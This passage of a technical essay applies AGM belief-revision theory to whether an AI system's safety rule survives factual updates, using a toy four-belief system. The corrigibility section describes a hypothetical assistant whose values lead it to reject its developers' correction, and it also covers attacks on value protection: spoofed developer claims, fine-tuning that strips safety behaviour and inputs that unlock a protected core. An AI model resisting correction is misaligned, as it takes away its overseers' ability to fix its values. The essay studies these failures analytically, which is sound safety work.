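- If φ∧ψ is consistent with K, both sides are K+(φ∧ψ).
- If φ is consistent with K but φ∧ψ is not, then K\*φ already contains ¬ψ. Adding ψ produces the inconsistent belief set, which contains everything, so Superexpansion holds. Subexpansion does not apply because its condition fails.

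The same result follows from the ranking of worlds, because trivial revision ranks all worlds outside [K] as equally plausible, which the postulates allow.

In the four-belief system, h is false in 8 of the 16 worlds. After learning ¬h, trivial revision leaves all 8 possible. The system no longer believes r, which is true in only 4 of them, and it also loses its belief about who the mayor is. Learning ¬m is just as destructive, so news about the town hall would remove the rule against helping to hurt people.

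*Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (Dalal, 1988) mentions the "admittedly trivial revision" as one of many that satisfy the AGM postulates. Parikh calls this revision unsatisfactory and proposes another axiom, P, to exclude it.

The postulates are very permissive even apart from the extreme case of trivial revision. When the system learns ¬h, it may move to any non-empty set of the 8 worlds where h is false, which allows 2⁸ − 1 = 255 different results. All of them satisfy all eight postulates, because the agent can rank the chosen worlds just below [K]. The system keeps r in only 15 of the 255. Exactly one result matches the table, and the postulates do not single it out. That result leaves open two worlds where m and r are true and h is false, which differ only in s.

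### Dalal's revision

Dalal proposed a rule that keeps far more of the agent's old beliefs. It ranks each world by its Hamming distance from the nearest world in [K], which is the number of letters whose truth values differ between the two. The agent adopts the φ-worlds with the smallest distance. Dalal proved that this rule also satisfies the postulates.

If the four-belief system learns ¬m, the nearest world differs only in m. The system keeps h, s and r, as the table requires. If it learns ¬h, one of the 8 worlds where h is false differs from the starting world in h alone, three differ in one further letter, three in two further letters, and one in all four. Dalal's rule leaves only the first of these open. The system keeps m and r, which is a great improvement on trivial revision. But it also keeps s, so it believes that C is not harmless and that it may give out instructions for making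 C. The bridge belief h → s survives, but it has no effect now that h is false.

Dalal deliberately avoided favouring any letter over another, so giving up s counts as just as large a change as giving up r. He also required that the result not depend on how the old beliefs are written down, and objected to methods that treat a database with separate entries a and b differently from one with the single entry a∧b. That objection is reasonable for databases, but his requirement also prevents a revision from taking into account that the system believes s only because it believes h.

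But the rule depends on the choice of letters, and Parikh points out that the same language can have more than one set of basic letters. If we replace s with a letter d, which is true when h and s are both true or both false, the letters m, h, d and r describe the same 16 worlds, and the system believes all four. When it learns ¬h, Dalal's rule again changes h alone, but now it keeps d, which makes s false. The beliefs and the new information are the same as before, but the system now believes that it may *not* give out the instructions. This is safer than keeping s, but it still does not match the table, where the system gives up s without adopting ¬s.

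Dalal's count is therefore not a neutral measure of how much an agent has changed its mind. Dalal suggested making some beliefs easier to give up than others as future work, which is the idea behind entrenchment.

### Removing a belief

Revision can also work in two steps. To learn that C is not harmless, the system first stops believing that it is harmless and then adds the news. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, expresses this as

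K\*φ = (K÷¬φ)+φ.

The first step is a contraction, which has its own six basic postulates. K÷φ must be a belief set, contain nothing that was not in K, and not contain φ unless φ is a logical truth. If φ was not in K, nothing changes. Removing logically equivalent sentences gives the same result. The sixth postulate, Recovery, requires that removing φ and then adding it back restore all the old beliefs. Two supplementary postulates cover the removal of "φ and ψ".

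The contraction step shows why news about chemistry can threaten r. Since the system believes h, its belief set also contains everything that follows from h, including "if r, then h". Together with r, that conditional implies h, so to stop believing h, the system has to give up either r or the conditional. A person would readily give up the conditional, because nobody holds such a belief in its own right. In a belief set, however, r and the conditional have the same status.

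Taken literally, minimal change would mean keeping as many beliefs as possible. The system would choose one of the largest subsets of K that do not imply h. Gärdenfors cites the "discomforting" result that this method leaves the agent with an opinion on everything after any revision that contradicts K. For example, the system has no opinion about b, but because it believes h, it also believes "h or b" and "h or not b". These two sentences together imply h, so it can't keep both, and a largest subset always keeps one of them. When the system learns that C is dangerous and adds ¬h, the sentence it kept implies either b or not b, so it forms an opinion about whether the town has a new bridge despite learning nothing about the bridge.

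The cautious alternative is to keep only the beliefs that all the largest subsets share. Combined with the Levi identity, this produces trivial revision. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson took a middle course, in which the agent selects some of the largest subsets and keeps the beliefs they share. Every contraction that satisfies the six basic postulates works this way. Whether the agent keeps r then depends on the selection, which the postulates leave to the agent.

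### Recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. In symbols,

K ⊆ (K÷φ)+φ.

This looks attractive to a developer because putting a belief back undoes its removal. The result is sensible in the four-belief system. If the system gives up h and s and later learns that C is harmless after all, it gets s back through the bridge belief.

But Recovery applies to every belief in K, whether or not it has a real connection with φ. For each old belief q, the contracted set must keep the conditional "if φ, then q". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. By Recovery, the reader must once again believe in both the son and the daughter, although the only evidence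 for them was the novel.

In the other example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. When they give up the belief that he is a criminal, they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Recovery requires them to keep the belief that if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer. When they later learn that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, they must conclude that he is a mass murderer.

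Recovery has no easy replacement. One proposal lets a contraction remove a belief only if that belief helps K to imply φ. For belief sets, this implies Recovery, although it looks weaker. Severe withdrawal avoids Recovery but would be worse for anyone who wants locality, because of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be removed without removing the other. For m and r, either giving up the belief about the mayor would force the system to give up its rule against helping to hurt people, or giving up that rule would force it to give up the belief about the mayor. *From Doyle to AGM* reports that no weaker replacement for Recovery has been widely accepted.

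Gärdenfors shows that the Levi identity produces a revision that satisfies the postulates even if the contraction violates Recovery. The suspicious conditionals that Recovery preserves have the form "if ¬φ, then q", and once the agent adds φ, they follow from it and add no information. Recovery does matter when a developer removes a belief without replacing it, as in unlearning.

### When the world has changed

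Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells her that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. But if they tell her that someone has since put a book on the table, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already.

Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, distinguish revision, which deals with new information about an unchanged world, from update, which deals with a change in the world. This sense of "update" is narrower than the one in "knowledge update", which covers both. They argue that the AGM postulates need drastic modification to describe update.

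Update takes each world in [K] separately, determines how it would change if φ became true, and collects the results. A world with only a book on the table stays the same, while a world with only a magazine becomes one with both. The agent is therefore unsure whether the magazine is on the table. She no longer believes that the book and magazine are not there together, even though the news was consistent with everything she believed.

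Revision could not have done this, because Vacuity rules it out. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, compares the two sets of postulates and finds that update has a weaker counterpart of Vacuity, which rules out change only if the agent already believes the input. The guarantee for r is also weaker. Suppose the system is unsure whether the town has a new bridge and then hears that builders have just finished one. The update postulates allow a world without a bridge to become one where the bridge exists and r is false. Only a sensible measure of closeness between worlds can exclude this absurd model of bridge-building.

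A change of mayor is normally an update. If A loses an election after the model's training data end, the old belief was true and the world has changed. If A was never the mayor and the training data were wrong, the correction is a revision. The four-belief system ends up with the same beliefs either way, provided it ranks worlds the same way in both cases, because [K] contains only one world. A system that also had beliefs about the past should still believe that A used to be the mayor after an update, but not after a revision.

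Friedman and Halpern think the contrast between static and changing worlds is somewhat misleading. They argue that revision depends on sentences keeping the same truth value, even if the world changes. "A is the mayor" can become false, but adding a date, as in "A is the mayor on 1 March 2026", keeps its truth value from changing. They show that if every sentence carries a date, update comes very close to meeting the requirements of revision.

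Dating beliefs could also help to protect values. If a system's beliefs cover only the period up to its knowledge cutoff, it holds no belief about who is mayor afterwards. The result of a later election then contradicts nothing, and Vacuity requires the revision to keep r. This works only if the system does not assume that mayors stay in office. It does not work for compound C, which was just as harmful before the cutoff as after it. The news that C is harmful still contradicts an old belief, and the postulates still allow all 255 results.

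## Ranking beliefs by entrenchment and exempting some from revision

When the four-belief system learns that compound C is harmful, the AGM postulates allow it to keep or drop r. To choose well, it needs a way to rank its beliefs by importance. Gärdenfors proposed a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, which orders beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up. When the agent has to give something up, it drops the least entrenched beliefs first.

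### Five postulates for a ranking

Write φ ≤ ψ if φ is at most as entrenched as ψ, and φ < ψ if it is strictly less entrenched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gärdenfors's five conditions:

| Postulate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | If φ ≤ ψ and ψ ≤ χ, then φ ≤ χ. |
| Dominance | If φ implies ψ, then φ ≤ ψ. |
| Conjunctiveness | Either φ ≤ φ∧ψ or ψ ≤ φ∧ψ. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those at the bottom of the ranking. |
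| Maximality | Only logical truths are at the top. |

Dominance holds because an agent cannot give up ψ and keep a belief that implies it. Conjunctiveness holds because an agent that gives up "φ and ψ" has to give up at least one of them. Together they imply that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct.

The first three postulates also imply that any two sentences are comparable, so in a small language we can write the ranking as numbers, with 0 for whatever the system does not believe. In terms of possible worlds, the rank of a belief is the distance from [K] to the most plausible world where that belief is false. A language with four letters has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 logically distinct sentences, but a developer can rank them all by ranking the 16 worlds.

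### The survival test

The rule for contraction is that a belief ψ stays in K÷φ exactly when

φ < φ∨ψ,

unless φ is a logical truth, in which case the agent removes nothing. The "or" looks odd. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, call the usual motivation for it "rather hard to understand" and note that it relies on the disputed Recovery postulate. One way to read the rule is that an agent who holds "φ or ψ" more firmly than φ has some ground for it besides φ, and so can keep ψ when φ goes.

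Let v be a value that the system believes, and let φ be an input that contradicts K. We can determine in three steps whether v survives.

1. By the Levi identity, the agent first removes ¬φ and then adds φ. So v is in K\*φ exactly when φ→v is in K÷¬φ.
2. The system believes ¬φ, which implies φ→v, so φ→v is already in K. By the contraction rule it stays exactly when ¬φ < ¬φ∨(φ→v).
3. The sentence ¬φ∨(φ→v) is logically equivalent to φ→v.

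Therefore v survives revision by φ exactly when

¬φ < φ→v.

*Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) gives an equivalent test, (φ→¬v) < (φ→v), which compares v directly with its negation, assuming φ is true.

A developer rarely needs to work out the rank of φ→v, because it is enough to rank the value v above ¬φ, the factual belief that the update will overturn. Since v implies φ→v, Dominance makes φ→v at least as entrenched as v. If v ranks above ¬φ, then φ→v does too, and v survives the update.

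### Ranks for the four-belief system

Give the system these ranks:

| Belief | In words | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| r | The system must refuse requests for help in hurting people. | 3 |
| s→h | The system may give out instructions for C only if C is harmless. | 2 |
| h | C is harmless. | 1 |
| h∨s | C is harmless, or the system may give out the instructions anyway. | 1 |

When the system learns ¬h, it has to give up h, which has rank 1. The rule r has rank 3, so it survives. The permission s survives only if ¬h→s ranks above h. But ¬h→s is logically equivalent to h∨s, which also has rank 1, so the system gives up s too.

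These ranks do slightly more than the table of wanted results asks. The sentence ¬h→¬s is equivalent to s→h, which at rank 2 is above h, so the system not only gives up s but comes to believe that it may not give out the instructions. The ranks of the two conditionals control this precisely. Because h is equivalent to (h∨s)∧(s→h), its rank must equal the lower of theirs, which leaves three kinds of case:

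| Rank of h∨s | Rank of s→h | What the system believes about s after learning ¬h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | It may not give out the instructions. |
| 1 | 1 | It has no opinion. |
| 2 | 1 | It may still give out the instructions. |

Only the middle row matches the wanted result exactly. A cautious developer might well prefer the first.

The rank of h∨s therefore shows whether the system believes s only because it believes h, information the belief set lacks. The two legal codes with the same age limit differed in the same way.

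The belief about the mayor shows why ranking a belief above ¬φ is sufficient but not necessary for keeping it. We can rank m at 1, level with h, and rank "m or h" and "m or s" at 2, since nothing connects the town hall with chemistry. When the system learns ¬h, it keeps m because "m or h" is more entrenched than h, even though m itself is not. When it learns ¬m, it keeps h and s for the same reason, and keeps r because 3 is greater than 1. Both rows of the original table are now correct, apart from the extra caution about s.

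### Where the ranks come from

That success depends on numbers chosen to produce it. A ranking with m at 3 and r at 1 would also satisfy the five postulates. Entrenchment generates exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight AGM postulates, so it does not narrow the choice they left open, and all 255 results are still available under some ranking. The theory specifies how a developer should use a ranking but not which one to use. *From Doyle to AGM* describes this as a practical obstacle for the whole field, because AGM theory needs a preference structure, such as an entrenchment ordering, but gives limited guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. Parikh's axiom P would rule out some rankings but would not determine the ranks.

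Gärdenfors held that more entrenched beliefs are those more useful in inquiry or deliberation, so an agent should give up a single observation before a law of nature, which explains much more. This advice makes sense for a scientist but does little to protect r, which explains nothing about the world. A developer who puts r at rank 3 does so because losing it would be dangerous, and the formal machinery works equally well whether the ranks reflect that danger or a belief's usefulness.

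The ranks can also change while the beliefs stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes operations that move a sentence up or down the ordering without adding it to or removing it from the belief set. Suppose an update lowered r from 3 to 1 and brought "h or r" down to 1 with it. The system would still assert r, and every test of its stated principles would give the same result as before, but the next piece of news about compound C would remove r.

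### Removing a belief without replacing it

For unlearning and other cases of pure removal, Rott and Pagnucco defend severe withdrawal, which has a simpler rule than AGM contraction. When the agent removes φ, it keeps only the beliefs that are strictly more entrenched than φ:

ψ stays exactly when φ < ψ.

Rott and Pagnucco argue that AGM contraction applies its own principles only partly. An agent that stops believing φ has to admit some worlds where φ is false, and AGM contraction admits the most plausible of them. But it still excludes other worlds, where φ is true, that may be at least as plausible. The agent has no reason to exclude these while admitting the others, so Rott and Pagnucco admit them all. Their principle is that if one thing ranks at least as high as another, the agent should treat it no worse.

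The drawback is that giving up one belief can remove unrelated ones. With the ranks above, a system that stops believing m also loses h and s, which have the same rank, and keeps only r. A system that stops believing r loses all four.

Rott and Pagnucco call this undesirable, a "bitter pill" that comes with their principles. They also show that it makes no difference to revision. After severe withdrawal of m, the system still believes "m or h" and "m or s", which have rank 2, so it regains h and s once it adds ¬m. The damage therefore remains only when a developer deletes a belief without replacing it. Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) take up an older suggestion that a reasonable contraction lies between AGM contraction and severe withdrawal. They study operators, called ring withdrawals, whose results fall in that range.

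Severe withdrawal also shows that ranking r highly does not by itself make an update local. The system only had to give up a belief about the mayor, but it also lost its knowledge of chemistry, even though it kept its most important value.

### Inputs that contradict the value itself

However high r ranks, the system must give it up when an input φ implies ¬r, because Success requires the system to accept φ. In that case r implies ¬φ, so Dominance ranks ¬φ at least as high as r. The survival test also fails, because φ→r is then equivalent to ¬φ, and no sentence ranks above itself. The same happens when the denial of r is only part of the input, as in "A is not the mayor, and the system may help people hurt others."

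The result is stranger when an input contradicts r only in combination with other beliefs. Suppose the system learns "if A is the mayor, the system need not refuse such requests", or m→¬r. This contradicts m∧r, which has rank 1, the rank of its weaker half, m. Because r has rank 3, the system keeps it, gives up m, and concludes that A is not the mayor. The update preserves a strongly entrenched value by giving up a factual belief, although the input contained no evidence about who holds the office. A developer who checked only that r had survived would count this update as a success.

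### Giving up Success

Several operators let an agent refuse an input. David Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, uses a set of core beliefs that cannot be revised. If the input is consistent with the core, the agent accepts it without removing any core belief. If the input contradicts the core, the agent keeps its existing beliefs. With r as the core, the four-belief system accepts ¬h and ¬m, keeps r both times, and ignores ¬r.

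Credibility-limited revision, due to Hansson and colleagues, is more general. It starts from a set C of credible sentences and an ordinary AGM revision:

- If φ is in C, the result is K\*φ.
- If φ is not in C, the result is K.

Hansson and colleagues suggest conditions on C. For instance, whatever follows from a credible sentence should be credible too, and if "φ or ψ" is credible, at least one of φ and ψ should be. They warn against requiring C to contain everything its members jointly imply, because φ and ¬φ can each be credible while their conjunction is not.

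Screening inputs isn't enough to protect r. The input ¬h is consistent with r, so any filter built around r lets it through. If the ordinary revision behind the filter is trivial revision, the system then keeps only ¬h and its consequences, and r is lost. Makinson's version avoids this by requiring the second step to leave the core unchanged. Hansson and colleagues identify a postulate that also protects r, strong regularity, which implies that if the system would reject ¬r, then r must be among its beliefs after every revision.

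Entrenchment can provide this property. Dropping Maximality while keeping the first four postulates allows r to share the top rank with the logical truths. The agent then rejects any input whose negation has the top rank. With r at that rank in the four-belief system, the ranking excludes the 8 worlds where r is false, and no input can move the system to one of them. *Credibility Limited Revision* proves that this construction satisfies strong regularity. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes rejected inputs as, in some sense, too remote for the agent to entertain.

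An agent that must accept or reject each input whole will waste information. If it receives "A is not the mayor, and the system may help people hurt others", it rejects both halves and still believes that A is the mayor. Selective revision handles this better because the agent first replaces the input with a weaker statement that follows from it, here ¬m (A is not the mayor), and revises by that. The method still requires someone to specify which part of the input to keep.

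*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) adds a middle level of credibility, at which the agent stops believing ¬φ without accepting φ. This suits a rumour that A has lost an election. It would be a bad response to a moderately credible claim that r is false, because a system with no opinion about r has already lost its protection.

Shielded contraction applies the same idea to removal. It works like ordinary contraction for sentences designated as retractable and leaves the beliefs unchanged when asked to remove any other sentence. Mercado (2023) gives the example of a robot, Asimov, that a user asks to attack someone called Alex. To comply, the robot would have to give up "I must not hurt Alex", which follows from its beliefs that Alex is human and that it must avoid hurting humans. The example shields both beliefs. If the developer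 shielded only the rule against hurting humans, the robot could keep the rule but stop believing that Alex is human, and the rule would no longer protect Alex. But shielding the factual belief as well means that the robot could never learn that Alex was a shop dummy, if that turned out to be true. To preserve a rule's effect as well as its wording, a developer therefore has to freeze some factual beliefs, which a knowledge update is supposed to be able to revise.

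### Protection against correction

The main objection to an immune core is that developers can make mistakes about values, and immunity would make those mistakes permanent. Suppose a hospital finds that the system refuses to explain a painful but necessary injection to a nurse, because r as written forbids helping to hurt anyone. The developer wants to replace r with a narrower rule against helping to hurt people without their consent. But the claim that the system may help the nurse contradicts r, so a system with r in its core would reject that claim however good the reasons for it were.

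Hase and colleagues discuss this problem under the name of corrigibility. They take the term from Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 called an AI system corrigible if humans can modify its behaviour even though it has an incentive not to change. The earlier example of an assistant that counts harm as −100 shows where such an incentive could come from. At a 0.1 probability of harm, that assistant values helping at −9. Suppose its developers decide that the harm should have counted as −5, which would make helping worth 0.5. The assistant's present values would still rate a version of itself that helped as doing badly. If it chose its own updates by those values, it would reject the correction, whether or not −100 had been a mistake.

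Hase and colleagues argue that a model's factual beliefs should be completely corrigible. If everyone trusted a new belief and wanted the model to adopt it, the model should do so no matter how badly it clashed with the old ones. They refer to W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones but none is beyond revision. They allow an exception for absurd updates such as 2+2=5 and admit that drastic updates are hard to evaluate. For example, nobody has a standard for judging whether a model told that the moon is made of cheese should conclude that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Their argument applies at least as strongly to values, where developers have even less reason to think that their first attempt was correct.

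The same paper also argues that models should resist some changes. Some users tell public chatbots false things, and attackers can train a model further to strip out its safety behaviour. Developers want a model to resist both. For changes to the weights, Hase and colleagues use resistance to mean making the change difficult, not impossible, for example through a mechanism that makes the model useless if someone tampers with it. They observe that evaluations of model editing do not distinguish cases where a model should defer from cases where it should refuse, and conclude that the editing problem is underdefined until someone decides which response is wanted.

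Both arguments can be right, because the Success postulate is a danger when a stranger supplies ¬r but a safeguard when the developer does. This suggests making immunity depend on who asks for the change, which is easy to express with ranks. In semi-revision, another operator without Success, an agent accepts a conflicting input only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts. If a user's inputs count as 2 and the developer's as 4, the developer can change both the belief about the mayor, which is at 1, and r, which is at 3, while a user can change only the belief about the mayor.

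Immunity could also vary over time. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) starts from a definition in which the set of credible worlds is part of the agent's current state of mind, so what the agent refuses to consider can change with each update. A developer could then unlock the core before correcting it, but an attacker would also have a reason to look for harmless-looking inputs that unlock it.

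Making immunity depend on the source works only if the system can identify the source. Hase and colleagues point out that a typical edit carries no record of where it came from. Anyone writing a prompt can claim to be the developer. Training examples have the same form whoever wrote them, so protecting the weights depends on controlling who can access them, which a ranking of beliefs cannot do.

A deeper problem is that ordinary knowledge updates come from the developer, the only source allowed to change r. If thousands of synthetic documents about a new mayor also happened to imply that the system need not refuse harmful requests, the developer's authority would allow the update to change r too. Immunity therefore has to depend on the update's purpose as well as its source. During a factual update, r should stay in the core so that an accidental conflict stops the update. Taking r out of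 the core to correct it should require a separate decision.

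## Parikh's relevance axiom and the separation of facts from values

A ranking of beliefs protects r only if someone gives r a high rank. Rohit Parikh's axiom P relies on subject matter instead. If Parikh turns out to be wrong about where his children are, his beliefs about a forthcoming election in India should stay the same, because the two subjects are unrelated. A developer might hope to protect values in the same way, so that a safety rule would survive news about chemistry because the rule is not about chemistry, regardless of how firmly the system holds the rule.

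### Splitting a belief set

Parikh first defines what it means for subjects to be unrelated. Divide the letters of the language into two groups, L₁ and L₂, with no letter in both. The groups split a belief set K if there is a sentence α in the letters of L₁ and a sentence β in the letters of L₂ such that

K = Cn(α, β).

Everything the agent believes then follows from one belief about each subject. Splittings into more groups work the same way. In one of Parikh's examples, with the letters renamed, an agent believes w∧(x∨y) and has no opinion about z. Its beliefs split the letters into three groups, {w}, {x, y} and {z}. The letters x and y stay together because the agent believes that at least one of them is true without knowing which.

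The groups L₁ and L₂ split K exactly when, for any two worlds in [K], the world that agrees with the first on the letters in L₁ and with the second on the letters in L₂ is also in [K]. For example, an agent who believes only x∨y allows a world where only x is true and a world where only y is true. Combining the false y from the first with the false x from the second gives a world where both are false, which the agent rules out, so x and y cannot be put in separate groups.

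A belief set can split in several ways, but Parikh proves that it has a unique finest splitting, which divides the letters at least as finely as any other. Given two splittings, we can cut the parts of one along the boundaries of the other. The smaller parts also form a splitting, because mixing worlds in [K] by one splitting and then by the other always gives a world in [K].

A sentence also has a definite subject, the smallest set of letters needed to express it. For example, "h, and either m or not m" is only about h. Van Benthem (2025), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, uses Craig's interpolation theorem to show that this set is unique. The theorem says that if one sentence implies another, some sentence using only the letters they share follows from the first and implies the second. So if a sentence had two different smallest sets of letters, it could also be expressed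 using only their overlap, which is smaller than either.

### The axiom

Suppose that L₁ and L₂ split K, so that K = Cn(α, β), and that the input φ uses only letters from L₁. Axiom P requires that

K\*φ = (Cn(α) \*′ φ) + β,

where \*′ is a revision function for the language L₁. The agent revises its beliefs about the subject of the news and keeps the others as they were. Parikh imagines believing that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, and nothing else. If he meets Susan and finds that she is not beautiful, he should still believe that Barbara is rich. It would be different if he had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model.

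Trivial revision violates P. In the four-belief system, it responds to ¬m by discarding r, although m and r belong to different parts. To show that P is compatible with the six basic AGM postulates, Parikh constructs a revision that satisfies all of them:

1. If φ is consistent with K, add it and remove nothing.
2. If φ contradicts K, find every part of the finest splitting that shares a letter with φ.
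3. Discard all beliefs about those parts, keep all the others, and add φ.

Suppose an agent believes w, x∨y and z, and learns that w and x are both false. This information concerns the parts {w} and {x, y}, so the agent discards its old beliefs in both and keeps only z. It gives up x∨y unnecessarily, since y could still be true. Parikh points out that the agent can use any other revision function within the affected parts instead of discarding everything there. He adds that an agent whose beliefs split into many small parts has much less to compute. According to *From Doyle to AGM*, relevance has since become a design criterion for practical revision operators.

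Parikh's construction breaks one of the supplementary postulates. The news ¬h is equivalent to two reports, "A is not the mayor or C is harmful" and "A is the mayor or C is harmful". If the four-belief system receives both at once, it treats them as news about C and keeps m. If it first revises by "A is not the mayor or C is harmful", which touches both letters, it discards m along with h, and adding the other report does not bring m back. This violates superexpansion, which requires any belief the system holds after the combined revision to also be held after the two steps. Parikh takes such cases as a reason to doubt the supplementary postulates. However, Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Full Characterization of Parikh's Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision*, report a 2015 proof by Pavlos Peppas and colleagues that P is compatible with all eight postulates.

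The same 2015 work distinguishes two readings of P. On the weak reading, K and K\*φ must contain the same sentences outside L₁. The strong reading also requires the change inside L₁ to depend only on what the agent believed about L₁.

Weak P prevents factual updates from changing an agent's values, but it lets those values influence the agent's factual conclusions. Suppose two systems use the same revision function and both believe that C is harmless and that its safety tests were genuine, but only one of them believes r. Both then learn that at least one of these two factual beliefs is false. Weak P allows the system with r to conclude that C is harmful while the other concludes that someone forged the tests. Strong P requires them to draw the same factual conclusion.

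### What P promises for values

If K splits into one group containing all the factual letters and another containing all the value letters, and the input is purely factual, even weak P guarantees that every value sentence in K stays and that no new one enters. The AGM postulates don't guarantee this when the input contradicts K. P also protects factual beliefs when the input is purely about values. When a developer tells the four-belief system that it may not give out instructions for C, the system keeps its belief that C is harmless.

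Under Bradley and List's condition, an agent's probability for a world is the product of a factual probability and an evaluative probability. Splitting is the all-or-nothing counterpart of this condition. It requires every factual state the agent considers possible to be compatible with every evaluative state it considers possible, and the mixing test checks for this compatibility.

Real beliefs may not divide into separate parts like this. Delgrande and Peppas argue in *Incorporating Relevance in Epistemic States in Belief Revision* that P may never apply in a sufficiently general language. Their example is Plato and a bird somewhere in Canada, two apparently unrelated individuals. An agent who can work out that Plato is not a bird needs beliefs that connect being human with being a bird, and a chain of such beliefs prevents the split. Beliefs about chemistry can be connected to rules of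 conduct in a similar way. The rule against helping to hurt people and the belief that nerve agents hurt people share the word "hurt". In a language that represents this word, the two may fall into the same part, and P would then not protect the rule from new information about nerve agents.

Some views about ethics make the connection even closer. Many philosophers hold that moral properties supervene on factual ones, so that two situations alike in every factual respect cannot differ morally. Van Benthem compares supervenience with implicit definition in logic. By Beth's theorem, if a first-order theory determines how a term applies once its other terms are fixed, it implies an explicit definition of that term using the others. So a system whose beliefs determined the moral description of every situation from its factual description would hold definitions of its moral terms in factual ones,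 and each definition would be a bridge belief. A system that is unsure which ethical theory is correct need not hold such definitions.

### Hidden bridge beliefs

In the four-belief system, the beliefs split too easily. [K] contains a single world, and mixing a world with itself gives the same world, so every letter forms its own part. P therefore treats C's harmlessness and the permission to explain how to make C as unrelated. When the system learns ¬h, P requires it to keep s as well as m and r. P excludes all but this one of the 255 results that the AGM postulates allowed for this input, and this result is wrong because the system now believes both that C is harmful and that it may give out the instructions.

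The bridge belief h → s is still in K, but it makes no difference to the splitting because

Cn(h, h → s) = Cn(h, s).

Once the belief set is closed under consequence, it no longer shows why s was believed. The same happens in every belief set that contains each letter or its negation, so P can detect fewer connections as a system learns more.

Restating P as a condition on plausibility rankings shows where it conflicts with the wanted result. For a belief set with an opinion on every letter, weak P holds exactly when each world is more plausible than any world that departs from the agent's beliefs on all the same letters and at least one more. So the world where only h is false must be more plausible than the world where h and s are both false. The table of wanted results requires the two to be equally plausible, because the system should end up with no opinion about s. For belief sets with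 no opinion on some letters, the condition compares whole parts of the finest splitting instead of single letters, and the two worlds must also agree about the parts they both contradict.

Aravanis and colleagues provide the corresponding condition for entrenchment, which counts how many independent supports a belief has. In the four-belief system, the possible supports are m, h, s and r. The only support for h is h itself, while either h or s would be enough to support h∨s. For a belief set with an opinion on every letter, weak P requires the better-supported belief to be more entrenched, so

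h < h∨s.

The ranking that made the system give up s put both sentences at rank 1, because s had no ground apart from h. P rules out that ranking and requires the kind under which the system may still give out the instructions. The excluded ranking violated P only for s, where violating it was right. It satisfied P for m and r, since "m or h" and "h or r" both ranked above h.

Delgrande and Peppas illustrate the problem with an agent that believes Alice and Bob were both at a party, then learns that Alice was not there. The agent should still believe that Bob was there if the two are strangers, but not if they are a couple who go everywhere together. But the belief that either both were there or neither was follows logically from the belief that both were, so the belief set is the same in both cases, and P requires the agent to keep its belief about Bob.

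Suppose the system starts with only m, r and the link s↔h, with neither h nor s settled. Then h and s fall into one part, and P does not determine what should happen inside it. If the system learns that C is harmful, this contradicts nothing it already holds, and it concludes that it may not give out the instructions. But if it is first told, wrongly, that C is harmless, it adds h and s, and the splitting no longer links them. When it later learns that C is harmful, P requires it to keep s. It therefore keeps a permission that it would have rejected if it had been told the truth at the start.

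In *Respecting relevance in belief change*, Makinson and Kourousias (2006) argue that whether violating P is undesirable or acceptable depends on the policy that guides the change. They consider an agent that believes p and q and has to give up p. A maxichoice contraction, which keeps as many beliefs as logically possible, may keep the link p↔q and drop q, although q is irrelevant to p in Parikh's sense. They find this acceptable if the agent holds the link more firmly than q. If p is h and q is s, the system keeps the link, adds ¬h and concludes that it may not give out the instructions, which is the cautious answer.

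They also doubt that single letters should be the only carriers of "epistemic significance", a policy they find convenient for computation but hard to justify in theory. For anyone who does want to respect relevance, they offer the simple method of rewriting K as separate beliefs about the parts of its finest splitting, then applying any AGM contraction to that list. In the four-belief system the list is m, h, s and r, so removing h leaves s untouched. Neither policy suits the whole system, because m and r should survive the news about C but s should not.

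### The choice of letters

How beliefs split also depends on which sentences count as letters. Parikh's children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a film together, and he believes that neither is home. If the letters are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", his beliefs split into one about each child, so when he finds Uma at home, P requires him to keep believing that Vikram is out. But he could instead use the letters "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is". He then keeps his belief that they are together and concludes that Vikram is home too. Parikh finds the second set of letters natural here, and his results hold for either choice.

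The same can happen with compound C and the letter d from the discussion of Dalal's rule, which is true when h and s are both true or both false. Any two of h, s and d determine the other, so any two of them can serve as letters beside m and r. Parikh's construction then gives these results:

| Letters | After learning ¬h | After learning ¬s |
|---|---|---|
| h and s | The system still believes s. | It still believes h. |
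| h and d | It believes ¬s. | It has no opinion about h. |
| s and d | It has no opinion about s. | It believes ¬h. |

No choice of letters gives the right answer in both columns of the table of wanted results. With s and d as letters, the system responds correctly to the news about C, but if a developer then forbids it to give out the instructions, it also comes to believe that C is harmful. With h and s, the ban doesn't change its beliefs about chemistry, but when it learns that C is harmful, it still treats giving out the instructions as permitted.

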